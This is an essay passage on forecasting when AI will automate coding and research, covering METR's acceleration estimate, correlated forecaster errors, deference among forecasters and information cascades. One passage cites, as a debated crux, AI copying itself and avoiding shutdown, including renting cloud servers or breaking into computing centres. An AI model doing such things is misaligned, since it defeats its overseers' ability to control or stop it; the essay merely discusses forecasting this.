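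METR's results and Naam's are compatible if AI is improving quickly at tasks with checkable answers and more slowly at the rest. In that case, Naam's gap is a stronger reason to doubt forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher than forecasts of an automated coder, because researchers have to choose questions and judge ambiguous results, while much of a programmer's work can be checked by running it. But the 25% success rate on OpenAI's code for running models shows that some coding is still difficult for AI.

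A 33-fold gap wouldn't necessarily delay the horizon method's date by much. If the forecasters had ignored the difference between benchmarks and real work, they would have to add log₂(33) ≈ 5 doublings, or about 20 months at four months each. But Kokotajlo already required a year-long horizon, far longer than most coding jobs, so he had presumably allowed for some difference. A growing gap would be a bigger problem, because the benchmark trend would then overstate the pace of progress as well as the current level.

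### What the median leaves out

A reader who knew only Kokotajlo's August median would have struggled to combine the two main pieces of news in November. METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests an earlier date and Naam's critique suggests a later one, but the reader couldn't tell from the median how much weight either deserves.

Someone who understood the model could see that the two findings affect different parts of it. Naam's criticism applies to the horizon method. It hardly affects the uplift method, which is about programmers doing their actual jobs and which all three forecasters gave the most weight.

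METR's finding is relevant to the uplift method, but its estimate can't be used directly in the formula because it covers all AI progress, not just coding. Lifland and colleagues explain that making overall progress 1.7 times as fast takes much more than making employees 1.7 times as productive. Coding uplift at Anthropic was therefore probably well above 2. Counting from early November, a reader who raised the uplift to 4, the figure Anthropic's staff had reported, would have forecast an automated coder in December 2027. If the reader had also used a doubling time of 3.6 months, the forecast would have been August 2027.

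That revision is in the same direction as the forecasters' own, but the reader would have had to trust METR to make it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Much of that evidence also had more than one plausible interpretation. Buck recommends mapping the steps one takes on faith, and trusting METR would now be the largest step on that map.

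A cautious reader who understood the model could also still have moved their forecast in the wrong direction. Someone who knew that people exaggerate uplift in self-reports might reasonably have set current uplift at 1.2 in August, which gives a forecast of May 2029. If the forecasters' current view is right, that reader would have done better to copy Kokotajlo's median.

### When three methods agree

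In August, Kokotajlo was struck that the horizon, uplift and revenue methods gave him "basically the same answer, independently". That agreement should have reassured him less if the methods could have been wrong for the same reasons.

Suppose each method's date has a typical error of 12 months, measured as a standard deviation. If the errors are unrelated, averaging the three dates reduces the typical error to 12 / √3, or about seven months. If each pair of errors has a correlation of r, the typical error of the average is

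12 × √((1 + 2r) / 3)

If the three methods' errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average of their dates has a typical error of about 11 months, so the two extra methods add almost nothing. The three dates would still be close together, with a usual spread of 12 × √(1 − r), or about five months, where r is the correlation. Unrelated methods would have a spread of 12 months. One should therefore expect close agreement from methods that share a large error.

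The same people chose the values for all three August methods, and all three relied on the same estimates of how effective compute would grow. The same improvements in coding models had raised time horizons, staff reports and company revenue. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views when choosing the values. They tried to choose them before looking at the results, but Lifland had already seen the simple uplift model's results when he chose his. Kokotajlo's fourth check compared the pace of progress with *AI 2027*, a scenario he had helped to write.

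Forecasts from separate organisations can share a model too. Thomas Kwa of METR forecasts 2032 using a model that METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes as a simplified version of the AI Futures Model. He chose his own parameter values, so his date is some evidence, but it can't reveal a mistake in the structure that both models share.

In November the forecasters again used several methods, this time to forecast the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher. Their full model gave a median of February 2027 when they kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement gave July or September 2027, and extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI had automated gave late 2027. Extending the speed-up that staff reported gave mid-2028. Most of these methods depend on METR's assessment of Anthropic or on reports from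 Anthropic and its staff, so if the company is progressing more slowly than these sources suggest, several of the forecasts will be too early at once.

METR's assessment was better evidence than the agreement in August between three of the forecasters' own methods, because different people made it, using internal records that the forecasters had not seen. It was reasonable for the forecasters to change their dates more in response to this one estimate than to that agreement, even though outsiders can't check most of the evidence behind the estimate.

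## Whether exchanging arguments changes forecasts

METR's assessment gave forecasters new evidence, but forecasters can also learn from each other's reasons. If those reasons are informative, well-informed people who exchange them should end up with forecasts that are closer together. Researchers have tested this several times since 2022. Most of the tests were about the risk that AI will destroy humanity. They are only indirect evidence about timelines, because someone can expect AGI in 2030 and still think it will be safe.

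### The persuasion tournament

The largest test was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. According to *The Extinction Tournament*, the plan was to bring subject experts and skilled forecasters together and let them converge on good predictions. Over four months, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters deliberated in four stages, working in teams that competed for money. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate, so participants had a reason to share their best arguments.

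*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views. The two groups disagreed most about AI.

One question did ask when a single AI system would be able to pass a two-hour Turing test against a judge trying to catch it out, answer questions in many fields, solve programming problems from job interviews, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* in 100 hours of play or less. Hadshar gives final medians of 2060 for the superforecasters and 2046 for the experts. Only about 34 superforecasters and 24 experts answered. These are the groups' forecasts after four months of discussion, so they don't show how much the discussion changed them.

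The teams also wrote down their arguments. People who forecast early dates pointed to the language models of the previous two years, the possibility that bigger models might be enough without new theory, and AI reaching milestones sooner than experts had predicted. People who forecast later dates argued that AGI would need new breakthroughs, that spending on training couldn't keep growing so fast, and that combining several skills in one system would be harder than mastering each. They also gave a reason unrelated to AGI, which was that nobody might bother to test a powerful AI on *Montezuma's Revenge*.

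Some of the evidence supported both early and late dates. A war could stop research or start an arms race, and AI had recently beaten predictions after decades of falling short of them. One team thought its members disagreed mainly because some extended the trend of the past year or two while others looked at the whole 75-year history of AI. More facts about either period wouldn't settle which one to use. Other arguments for early dates simply cited Cotra, Kurzweil and Metaculus, which gave teammates a reason to defer but no new information about AI.

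### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people. The main question was how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters. The 11 concerned participants were all experts, and were recruited through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and through the wider effective altruism community. For eight weeks both groups read, debated and looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

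The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. The gap narrowed by a fifth, almost entirely because the concerned group's median fell, but the debate doesn't account for all of that fall. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

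The institute considered four explanations for the disagreement. One was that participants hadn't made enough effort or hadn't understood each other. The study found moderate evidence against this, since everyone put in at least 25 hours and each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

Different expectations for the next few years also explained little of the disagreement. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. A typical pair of opponents were 22.7 percentage points apart, and learning the answer should narrow that gap by only 1.2 points on average, or about 5%. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would make them more concerned. The concerned group would worry less if years of progress passed without one. Near-term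 economic effects and many measures of AI ability were weak cruxes.

Even this crux was loosely worded. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether "avoiding shutdown" meant renting spare servers from several cloud companies or the much harder task of breaking into secure computing centres.

The groups' long-term expectations are the part of the study most relevant to timelines. Both groups thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, with medians of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force determining the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The groups gave fairly similar chances of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics,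 though this counted outcomes less severe than extinction. A large part of their disagreement about this century was therefore about timing.

The fourth explanation was a difference in worldview that goes beyond AI. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they doubted that theoretical arguments with many steps could predict the future. If an argument has five steps and each is 80% likely given the ones before, the chance that all five hold is about 33%. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight.

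### How much a question is worth

The institute scores a crux by its *value of information*, or how much a person expects the answer to change their forecast, so even a shocking event scores low if it will almost certainly never happen.

In one of the institute's examples, a concerned participant gives a 25% chance of catastrophe. They think a certain question has a 20% chance of resolving "yes", which would lower their estimate to 6.2%. A "no" would raise it to 29.7%. The weighted average is still 25%, as it should be for a coherent forecaster, but the person expects to be less uncertain afterwards. A standard measure of the uncertainty in a probability p, in bits, is

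−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This gives an uncertainty of 0.811 bits at 25%, 0.335 at 6.2% and 0.878 at 29.7%. The expected uncertainty after the answer is 0.2 × 0.335 + 0.8 × 0.878 ≈ 0.769 bits, about 5% lower than before. Learning whether the catastrophe would happen would remove all the uncertainty, so the answer to this question is expected to give about 5% as much information. At least half the participants in each group had a crux that was roughly this informative or more so.

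In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters to find more informative questions. They asked each person to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then to name events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would significantly change that estimate. They turned the answers into 75 questions, and eight superforecasters said how each outcome would affect their own forecasts.

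The researchers then compared 13 of these questions with the ten most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative (p = 0.025). The best question overall, whether AI would cause large-scale deaths without an effective response, was worth 6.34% of the oracle's answer, while the best popular question was worth 0.28%.

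The comparison was slightly unfair to the platforms, because their users weren't trying to find clues about extinction. It also relied on eight people's quick guesses about how they would react to events, and their actual reactions may differ. The ranking could be quite different for timelines. A popular question about when machines will match human intelligence scored only 0.14% as a clue about extinction, but it is almost the same as the timeline question.

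### Three forecasters compare their reasons

In 2023 Cotra, Kokotajlo and colleagues held a three-hour written discussion about when AI would be able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, had a median forecast of four years, Cotra had 13, and Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, had 40.

Cotra and Kokotajlo agreed on most of the argument but differed on whether AI would reach this level while companies could still grow their training runs quickly just by spending more. Cotra expected a single run to cost tens of billions of dollars within three or four years, after which growth would slow because it would need new data centres and chip factories. She gave a 25% chance that AI could do the remote jobs by then, while Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not. Cotra remarked that the difference between 25% and 50% was "literally one bit of evidence", which is easy to find but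 hard to argue about.

Erdil's disagreement was different. He gave a 50% chance that models based on computing power captured most of what mattered, and said that if he had fully accepted them, he would have roughly agreed with Cotra. Much of the extra 27 years in his forecast came from the chance that the models were missing something important. Any particular thing he could name was unlikely to be it, so the others had no specific objection to refute.

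They did find one result that would move Erdil substantially towards the others' views, namely an AI trained on some kinds of video game quickly learning a very different kind. Neither he nor Cotra expected this soon. Erdil thought AI without this ability would struggle to replace people across the economy, but Cotra thought AI trained directly to do AI research could speed up that research anyway.

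Erdil and Kokotajlo also allowed for delays differently. Erdil preferred to multiply his estimates, so a longer forecast got a longer delay. Kokotajlo added about three years, because he thought people underestimate delays when they imagine a series of steps but not when they extend a trend.

At the end, Kokotajlo sketched a scenario that led to superintelligence in late 2026. For every stage of the scenario, each participant estimated the chance of AGI by 2027 if events got that far.

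| Stage of the scenario | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before it begins | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| Early 2024: a model better than GPT-4 can operate a computer | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| Late 2024: it becomes a popular general assistant | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| Early 2025: a bigger model plays some games decently on the first try | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| Late 2025: millions treat AI as a coworker, and it reportedly doubles AI researchers' productivity | 90% | 75% | 30% |
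| Early 2026: AI does almost all of its developer's research | 95% | 87% | 95% |

Cotra's estimates rise fairly steadily, while Erdil's stay low until AI is doing nearly all the research. In this scenario, someone relying on Erdil's estimates would have had about six months' warning of superintelligence. Erdil later said that his 95% estimate assumed AI could also run the rest of the company, and that it would otherwise be much lower. He also warned that the stages were too vague for anyone to be sure when they had happened. Kokotajlo has since judged that AI had reached roughly the late-2025 stage, a few months behind schedule.

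None of the three announced a new median at the end of the discussion. In later comments, Cotra reported much shorter timelines, mainly because AI's performance on tasks lasting a few hours had improved almost twice as fast as she expected. Erdil had moved from 40 years to 30, and Kokotajlo still said 2027. Cotra had also expected AI assistants that could book flights and shop for her, and she counted their absence as evidence for later dates. Kokotajlo gave it little weight. Cotra wrote that her timelines would have matched his if the assistants had arrived too. The changes came from new evidence, but the discussion lets readers see why the same evidence moved the three forecasters by different amounts.

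### Three cruxes behind the published dates

Sarma and colleagues sort the wider disagreement about AGI into three cruxes.

| Crux | Question | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Can existing methods reach AGI with more computing power and data? | Whether models from training runs costing $10 billion or more can handle truly unfamiliar problems |
| Diffusion | How quickly would AGI change the economy? | Perhaps nothing until much more capable AI meets real regulations and workplaces |
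| Takeoff | How quickly will AI improve once it matches humans at key tasks? | How much AI research is done by AI, and whether progress then speeds up |

People who think existing methods are enough, and that AI will speed up its own development, expect AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Those who think AGI needs some targeted new ideas tend to say the mid-2030s or 2040s, and those who expect deep learning to reach fundamental limits say the 2050s or later. People who expect AI to be adopted slowly put the economic effects in the 2040s or later, regardless of when they expect AGI.

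Erdil's doubts about unfamiliar games are relevant to the capability crux. METR's November finding about Anthropic mostly concerns takeoff and is almost no evidence about diffusion. Sarma and colleagues warn that automating more research might only keep progress at its existing pace, so METR's estimate that overall progress had doubled is better evidence about takeoff than a count of automated tasks.

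### Why people barely moved

The concerned group's arguments may have been weak, as many sceptics thought. But superforecasters have since repeatedly underestimated AI progress, so their reaction isn't a reliable test of whether an argument about AI is good.

People who start from different assumptions can still disagree after accepting the same argument. Suppose both groups in the 2023 study had accepted an argument that should multiply the odds of catastrophe by four. The sceptics would have gone from 0.1% to 0.4%, and the concerned group from 25% to 57%. Both would have reasoned correctly, but the gap between them would have more than doubled in percentage points.

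Karger and colleagues suspect that participants in the 2022 tournament looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on distant questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated how worried the others were. This difference between long-run and short-run forecasts is weak evidence of bias, since anyone who expects danger only from much more advanced AI would forecast the same way. Their overestimate of other participants' worry is harder to explain without some bias.

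Lack of time is probably only part of the answer. Participants in the 2023 study spent an average of 55 hours on 38 questions, or less than an hour and a half on each. But Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil had each spent hundreds of hours or more on timelines, and their medians still spanned 36 years.

More agreement wouldn't necessarily have made the forecasts better. If the tournament's superforecasters had moved from 2060 to 2053 and its experts from 2046 to 2053, the average of the two groups' dates would have stayed the same. Discussion improves a pooled forecast only if it moves the average closer to the truth. Discussion did that for the Good Judgment Project's teams, but only on short-term questions. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on the tournament's resolved questions, so those results don't show which group should have moved.

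Some forecasters complain instead that published forecasts rarely come with reasons anyone else can use. Tournaments include dozens of questions, so forecasters do best by making a quick, roughly right estimate on each. They explain their estimates in many comments of uneven quality, without a model whose numbers a reader could change. One critic searched the 150-page report on the 2023 study for several well-known models of AI progress and risk, and found only two references, both to a podcast. He runs a company that builds forecasting systems that show their reasoning, so he has a commercial interest in this complaint, but the models in the last two sections support it. Readers could correct Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress because she had published it, but a forecast of 0.12% without published reasoning gives them no assumptions to correct.

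The critic would like opponents to write up a shared view themselves. In 2019 Scott Alexander had eight pairs of opponents try this, each on a different controversial topic. Four pairs reached a common conclusion, including the pair that wrote about the economic effects of automation by AI. The participants were volunteers and the topics varied, so these results don't show that the method would work for timelines.

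For both groups of 2023 participants, one of the most informative questions about AI risk was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. The institute thinks this is mainly because participants would take such a change as a sign of surprising new information, though some might just follow their peers.

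## How much experts rely on one another, and what that does to a field

A forecast date doesn't show whether the forecaster worked it out or took it from someone else. If two researchers study the question separately and both arrive at 2035, a reader has two pieces of evidence for that date, but only one if both took it from a third person. Agreement among AI forecasters is therefore weaker evidence the more they copy.

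### Whom people said they followed in 2022

In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (2022), Sam Clarke suspected that few of the people who quote a timeline have formed their own view, and that most of what they know may come from the same ten or so people. If they treat each other's forecasts as independent, they will become too confident. They may even think the question is nearly settled, because they keep hearing the same answers.

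A commenter recalled that in 2018 more than a dozen people said AI would soon pass a certain threshold. When asked why, they said that clever people they trusted believed it, and some of those people had heard it from Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. Hassabis turned out to be right about a year later, but the others' agreement had added little or no evidence beyond his opinion.

Clarke then ran a survey on the EA Forum and LessWrong, two discussion sites popular with people who worry about advanced AI. He asked respondents whom they deferred to most, second-most and third-most on AI timelines. They could name themselves if they relied on their own independent impression. Anyone could answer, and 91 people did.

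In Clarke's *Deference on AI timelines* (2023), respondents most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, each at least twice as often as anyone else. Next came Daniel Kokotajlo, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky, each with about twice as many mentions as anyone below them. When Clarke gave three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third, the order changed slightly but the overall picture did not. Metaculus and the surveys of AI researchers ranked lower than he had expected.

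Clarke put Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano in one group because their views depend on similar assumptions or arguments. Karnofsky's own forecast seems to have relied mainly on Cotra's biological anchors report, so a respondent who named both was largely citing a single source. Anyone who adopted Cotra's date also accepted her low estimate of how fast algorithms improve, probably without knowing it.

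The survey is a rough guide at best. The people who answered may not be typical even of those two sites' users, let alone of people who make decisions about AI. Clarke also asked for a ranking without weights, so someone who relied on Cotra for nearly everything and someone who relied on her slightly more than on two others would both rank her first.

The number of people who named themselves is especially doubtful, because having one's own view is a mark of status in these communities. One participant who read the results thought they had probably claimed a view of their own when they had mostly picked up the beliefs of the people around them, including dates from Cotra and Kokotajlo. Some of the less popular forecasters may have deferred to Cotra themselves, which this kind of survey can't detect.

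### Links between the forecasters

The forecasters whom others follow also rely on one another. These are some of the links they have described or that are clear from their published work.

| Who | Relied on | For what |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 2021 | Cotra | Most of his overall forecast |
| Kokotajlo, early 2020s | Cotra | The structure of a model, with his own inputs |
| Cotra, around the start of 2025 | Ryan Greenblatt and other engineers at Redwood and METR | Her overall timeline |
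| Thomas Kwa, February 2026 | AI Futures Project | The structure of a model, with his own inputs |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Eli Lifland and Greenblatt | Part of his estimate of how fast coding uplift grows |

Someone who chose to follow Cotra on AI timelines in 2022 and kept doing so would by 2025 have been following Greenblatt to a large extent. When judging how much the lack of useful AI assistants mattered, Cotra largely deferred to her social circle, which thought it unimportant.

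In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues were equally open that Kokotajlo had chosen a doubling time of five months for the gain from AI coding help partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt. Anthropic's staff surveys suggested three and a half months. In the simplest version of the model, the longer figure delays the automated coder by six months. METR's findings in November suggest that he had adjusted in the wrong direction, though they measured AI progress as a whole and not the gain from coding help.

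Greenblatt called his own guesses "pretty reflectively unstable" in a 2026 piece for Redwood Research, where he raised his probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. Commenting on the AI Futures Project's April update the same year, he first placed himself between Kokotajlo and Lifland, then looked at his numbers more closely and found he was quite close to Lifland. This is a reason to give less weight to agreement among the three. If Kokotajlo moves towards Greenblatt while Greenblatt uses Kokotajlo and Lifland as reference points, their forecasts could converge without any of them learning anything new about AI.

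Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts haven't converged much so far. A reader of the August update noticed that their dates for TED-AI were no closer together than before, even though Kokotajlo's was less than two and a half years away. One of the forecasters agreed that this was somewhat concerning, and another said it was causing him increasing angst. Their disagreement is also mildly reassuring, because they shared a model and most of their evidence but were evidently not just copying each other. Others say they hardly defer at all. A commenter on *Broad Timelines*, an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, gave even odds of fully automated AI research within five years and thought that deferring to other experts wouldn't make this estimate much later.

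Copying can also affect where money goes. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), Yudkowsky claims that Open Philanthropy and the effective altruism movement around it reached bad timelines through invalid reasoning, and that these beliefs controlled funding. He published the claim to invite refutation, but he is not neutral, because he has attacked Cotra's method since 2021.

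Kokotajlo went through the spreadsheet from Cotra's report, changed each input to what he thought was right and got a median of about 2030. A critic told him that a model which can give 2030 or 2050 equally well only makes an intuition look rigorous. He replied that working with the model had changed his intuitions. Kokotajlo and the people who adopted Cotra's date in 2020 all relied on her, but he adopted her method instead of her date, and his date was about 20 years earlier than theirs.

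### What dependent forecasts are worth

The calculation for Kokotajlo's three methods also works for any number of forecasters. If n forecasters each have the same typical error, σ, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, the expected squared error of their average is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

The average of k independent forecasters would have an expected squared error of σ² / k. The two are equal when

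k = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

so k is the number of independent forecasters that the group is worth. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, analysed this problem for decision-makers who consult several experts.

| Correlation of errors | 3 forecasters are worth | 10 are worth | 100 are worth | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 | none |
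| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

If the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of ρ, then averaging forecasts can't give more information than 1/ρ independent forecasters would, however many people are surveyed. With a correlation of 0.5, ten forecasters give about as much information as 1.8 independent ones, and no number of forecasters gives more than two would. A survey of 2,778 researchers can therefore contain much less information than its size suggests.

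Correlations of 0.5 or more are common. Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* describes a study in which 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine used the same five facts to forecast how many advertising pages it would sell. The average correlation between their forecasts was 0.60. Other studies found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. These figures may exaggerate the problem, because the formula uses the correlation between errors, and forecasts also agree when they are right. If the errors of the *Time* staff did have a correlation of 0.60, the 13 together were worth about 1.6 independent forecasters.

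Nobody can measure how correlated experts' errors are on AGI dates, because that would take many resolved questions and AGI's arrival will resolve only one. Shorter-term questions give a hint. Most of the LEAP panel, the superforecasters and the surveyed researchers underestimated how fast AI would progress in mathematics, and when most members of a group miss in the same direction, their errors are probably highly correlated.

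The formula also helps in choosing whom to add to a pool. Broomell and Budescu cite work by Robin Hogarth showing that a new expert who lowers the group's average correlation can be more valuable than one with a better individual record. Suppose a third forecaster joins two whose errors are typically ten years and have a correlation of 0.8. The next table assumes that nobody is consistently early or late and that the pool is a simple average.

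| Third forecaster | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 9.5 years |
| Equally accurate, with the same correlation of 0.8 | 9.3 years |
| Typical error of 12 years, unrelated to the others | 7.5 years |
| Typical error of 25 years, unrelated to the others | 10.5 years |

A slightly worse forecaster who makes different mistakes helps far more than another good one who makes the same mistakes. But independence doesn't make up for being very inaccurate, as the last row shows. *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods* tested averages of people's estimates of correlations. Adding experts usually improved accuracy much more than having one expert use extra methods, and keeping only the individually best experts improved it most. It isn't clear how to apply that last result to AGI, because nobody knows who the best forecasters are.

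### How a group can lock onto a wrong answer

The formula has a fixed correlation, but people in a group can also create correlation by watching what the others do. Economists call the extreme case an information cascade. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that a cascade can happen even when everyone reasons perfectly.

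Suppose people decide in turn whether AGI will arrive before 2040, with no initial reason to favour either answer. Each has done private research that points to the right answer 70% of the time. They can see earlier answers but not the research behind them. Anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced follows their own research.

The first person reports what their research suggests. The second does too, because if their research disagrees with the first answer, the evidence is balanced. If the first two answers match and the third person's research points the other way, the third has two pieces of evidence against one, and the sensible choice is to go along with the others. The fourth person knows that the third would have given this answer whatever their research showed, so the third answer adds no information and the fourth is in the same position as the third. From then on everyone gives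 the same answer.

If the first two people disagree, their answers cancel out and the third starts afresh. Each pair is both right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, both wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and split with probability 0.42. The first pair to agree fixes the group's answer, so the chance that the group locks onto the wrong one is

0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49) ≈ 16%

If eleven people had instead voted without seeing one another's answers, the majority would have been wrong only about 8% of the time. In the original model, undecided people toss a coin. The group then goes wrong about 25% of the time, because the third person can no longer be sure what the second person's research showed.

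*AI in Information Cascades* (Wang, 2026) gives a similar example with financial analysts. After two matching recommendations to buy a stock, an observer should be 84.5% confident that it is good, and later recommendations don't change that figure. In the AGI example, someone who has heard the same answer from a hundred people in a cascade should be no more confident than someone who has heard it from two. Wang is mainly concerned that many people now consult the same AI systems, which gives them a shared signal even if they never see each other's choices. This makes identical choices more common, but people who know about the shared signal can discount the agreement and rely more on their own evidence.

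Cascades are also fragile, because they rest on little evidence. In the AGI example, one new public finding pointing the other way, as reliable as one person's research, would be enough for the next person to follow their own research again. Many forecasters moved their dates within weeks of METR's November estimate. People in a fragile cascade would move that quickly, but so would people with well-founded views who saw strong evidence, so the shift doesn't show that there had been a cascade.

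Real people follow others less consistently than the model predicts. In laboratory versions of the game with 40 players, theory predicts a cascade every time, but one formed and lasted in only 8 of 116 rounds. But *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) cites an experiment in which financial professionals from the Chicago Board of Trade followed other people's wrong choices against their own information. It also mentions patients who turned down good kidneys for transplant because earlier patients in the queue had refused them.

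Unlike the people in the model, AI forecasters can change their minds, and they usually publish a probability or a date, which reveals more than a yes or no. Some also publish their reasons, which helps even more. When others can see the evidence behind earlier forecasts, even a forecaster who goes along with the crowd adds their own evidence to the common pool, and enough contrary evidence eventually corrects the group.

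If cascades affect AI timelines, the direction isn't obvious. Kokotajlo once argued that they made forecast dates too late. He had asked readers for both their independent impressions and their all-things-considered views, and the independent impressions gave earlier dates. He also thought that people with short timelines often kept quiet, partly because outsiders considered such views crazy. He called this weak evidence.

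The pressure may now go the other way in some circles. In February 2026, 59 people at a meeting of AI safety leaders and others who work on existential risk gave 2033 as their median date for even odds of AGI. A critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of beliefs, given them memos by some of the group's most central members to read, and then presented their answers as the view of the field's leaders. The criticism wasn't specifically about timelines, but it shows how 59 answers could provide only as much evidence as a much smaller number of independent ones.

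### When more understanding helps the group

When more members of a field understand the arguments, they can expose mistakes that copying would hide. This helps the field if they find different mistakes, but study can also make people more alike. Broomell and Budescu quote a list of reasons why experts' errors overlap, including similar training, the same data, public reports and open discussion, none of which requires one expert to defer to another.

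Reading the same source can make each expert more accurate but their average less accurate. For example, if ten people each have a typical error of ten years, and their errors have a correlation of 0.2, their average has a typical error of 5.3 years. They then all read the same excellent report, which reduces each person's typical error to eight years. But they now share the report's mistakes, so the correlation rises to 0.6 and the typical error of their average rises to 6.4 years. The average would have improved if the correlation had risen to less than about 0.38.

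Cotra's report could have had this effect on people who studied it but accepted her figure for algorithms. The few readers who questioned that figure helped the field more than another careful reader who agreed with it. In *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*, Jacobs (1995) suggests training experts so that their opinions stay relatively independent. For AI timelines, this might mean giving newcomers different reports to read first, or asking them to write down a date and their reasons before they see anyone else's.

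Ignoring every published forecast isn't a solution, because an untrained newcomer who does that may be as inaccurate as the forecaster in the last row of the table above. A pooled forecast can give such people less weight, but someone has to decide who they are.

Real crowds gain less from averaging than these examples might suggest. Reia and Fontanari (2020), in *Wisdom of crowds*, studied the Survey of Professional Forecasters, in which economists predict figures for the American economy. In a simulated crowd of unbiased forecasters, the average was almost always more accurate than most individual forecasts. The economists' average had only a moderate advantage, probably because they shared some errors. It also tended to be less accurate when they disagreed more. Wide disagreement about AGI timelines may likewise be a sign that the question is hard, and it doesn't guarantee that errors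 will cancel out.

### Who hears from whom

*When is a crowd wise?* (2014) cites a 2011 study by Lorenz and colleagues in which seeing other people's answers made estimates more alike and could make the crowd less accurate. *Social Connection Induces Cultural Contraction* (2018) describes a later experiment by Becker, Brackbill and Centola, in which people in networks worked on an estimation task and the effect depended on who saw whose answers. Influence pulled the group away from the truth when a few people were at the centre of the network, but towards it in decentralised networks, because there the most accurate people were the least willing to change their answers and the others moved towards them.

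The network in Clarke's survey looks centralised, with Cotra near the middle, so her error about algorithms spread to everyone who used her date. The good result in decentralised networks also depends on accurate people sticking to their estimates. People in an experiment may have a fair idea of how much they know, but AI forecasters have had little feedback on their long-range forecasts, and the most stubborn ones aren't necessarily the most accurate.

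Centralisation seems to cause trouble in laboratory science too. *Social Connection Induces Cultural Contraction* reports on communities of scientists who published claims about how particular drugs affect particular genes. When a few scientists had worked on several papers making the same claim, the papers tended to use the same methods and cite the same literature, and the claim was much less likely to hold up when others repeated the work.

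The philosopher Kevin Zollman found another possible benefit of limited contact. In his 2007 model, scientists repeatedly choose between an old method with a known success rate and a new one that may be better or worse. Each scientist uses whichever method looks better, then updates on their own results and those of the colleagues they hear from. If everyone gives up on the new method, nobody produces more evidence about it, so the community can permanently lose a good method. In Zollman's simulations, communities where each scientist heard from only two colleagues took longer to settle on a method than those where everyone heard from everyone, but they settled on the better method more often.

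Suppose an old method works half the time and a new one works 60% of the time, but scientists know only that the new one's success rate is either 60% or 40%. Three scientists each try the new method ten times, and each gives up on it if fewer than half the results they see are successes. If they share all 30 results at once, there is about a 10% chance that all three give up. If each sees only their own ten results, there is a 42% chance that at least one gives up, but only a 0.5% chance that all three do. Anyone who carries on can later show the others that the new method works.

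Zollman reported in 2010 that stubbornness can have the same effect as limited contact, because scientists who begin with strong beliefs keep testing a method after a run of bad luck. But if stubborn scientists also have limited contact, they may never agree. In 2017 Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor found that limited contact helps mainly when the problem is hard, meaning that there are few scientists, the experiments are small and the two methods are almost equally good.

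These models fit only part of the timelines debate. New AI systems come out whatever forecasters believe, so a field that wrongly settles on 2050 will still get evidence against it. Abandoning a forecasting method too early is a greater danger. If everyone had kept extrapolating time horizons in 2026, for instance, nobody would have found out whether forecasting from coding uplift works better.

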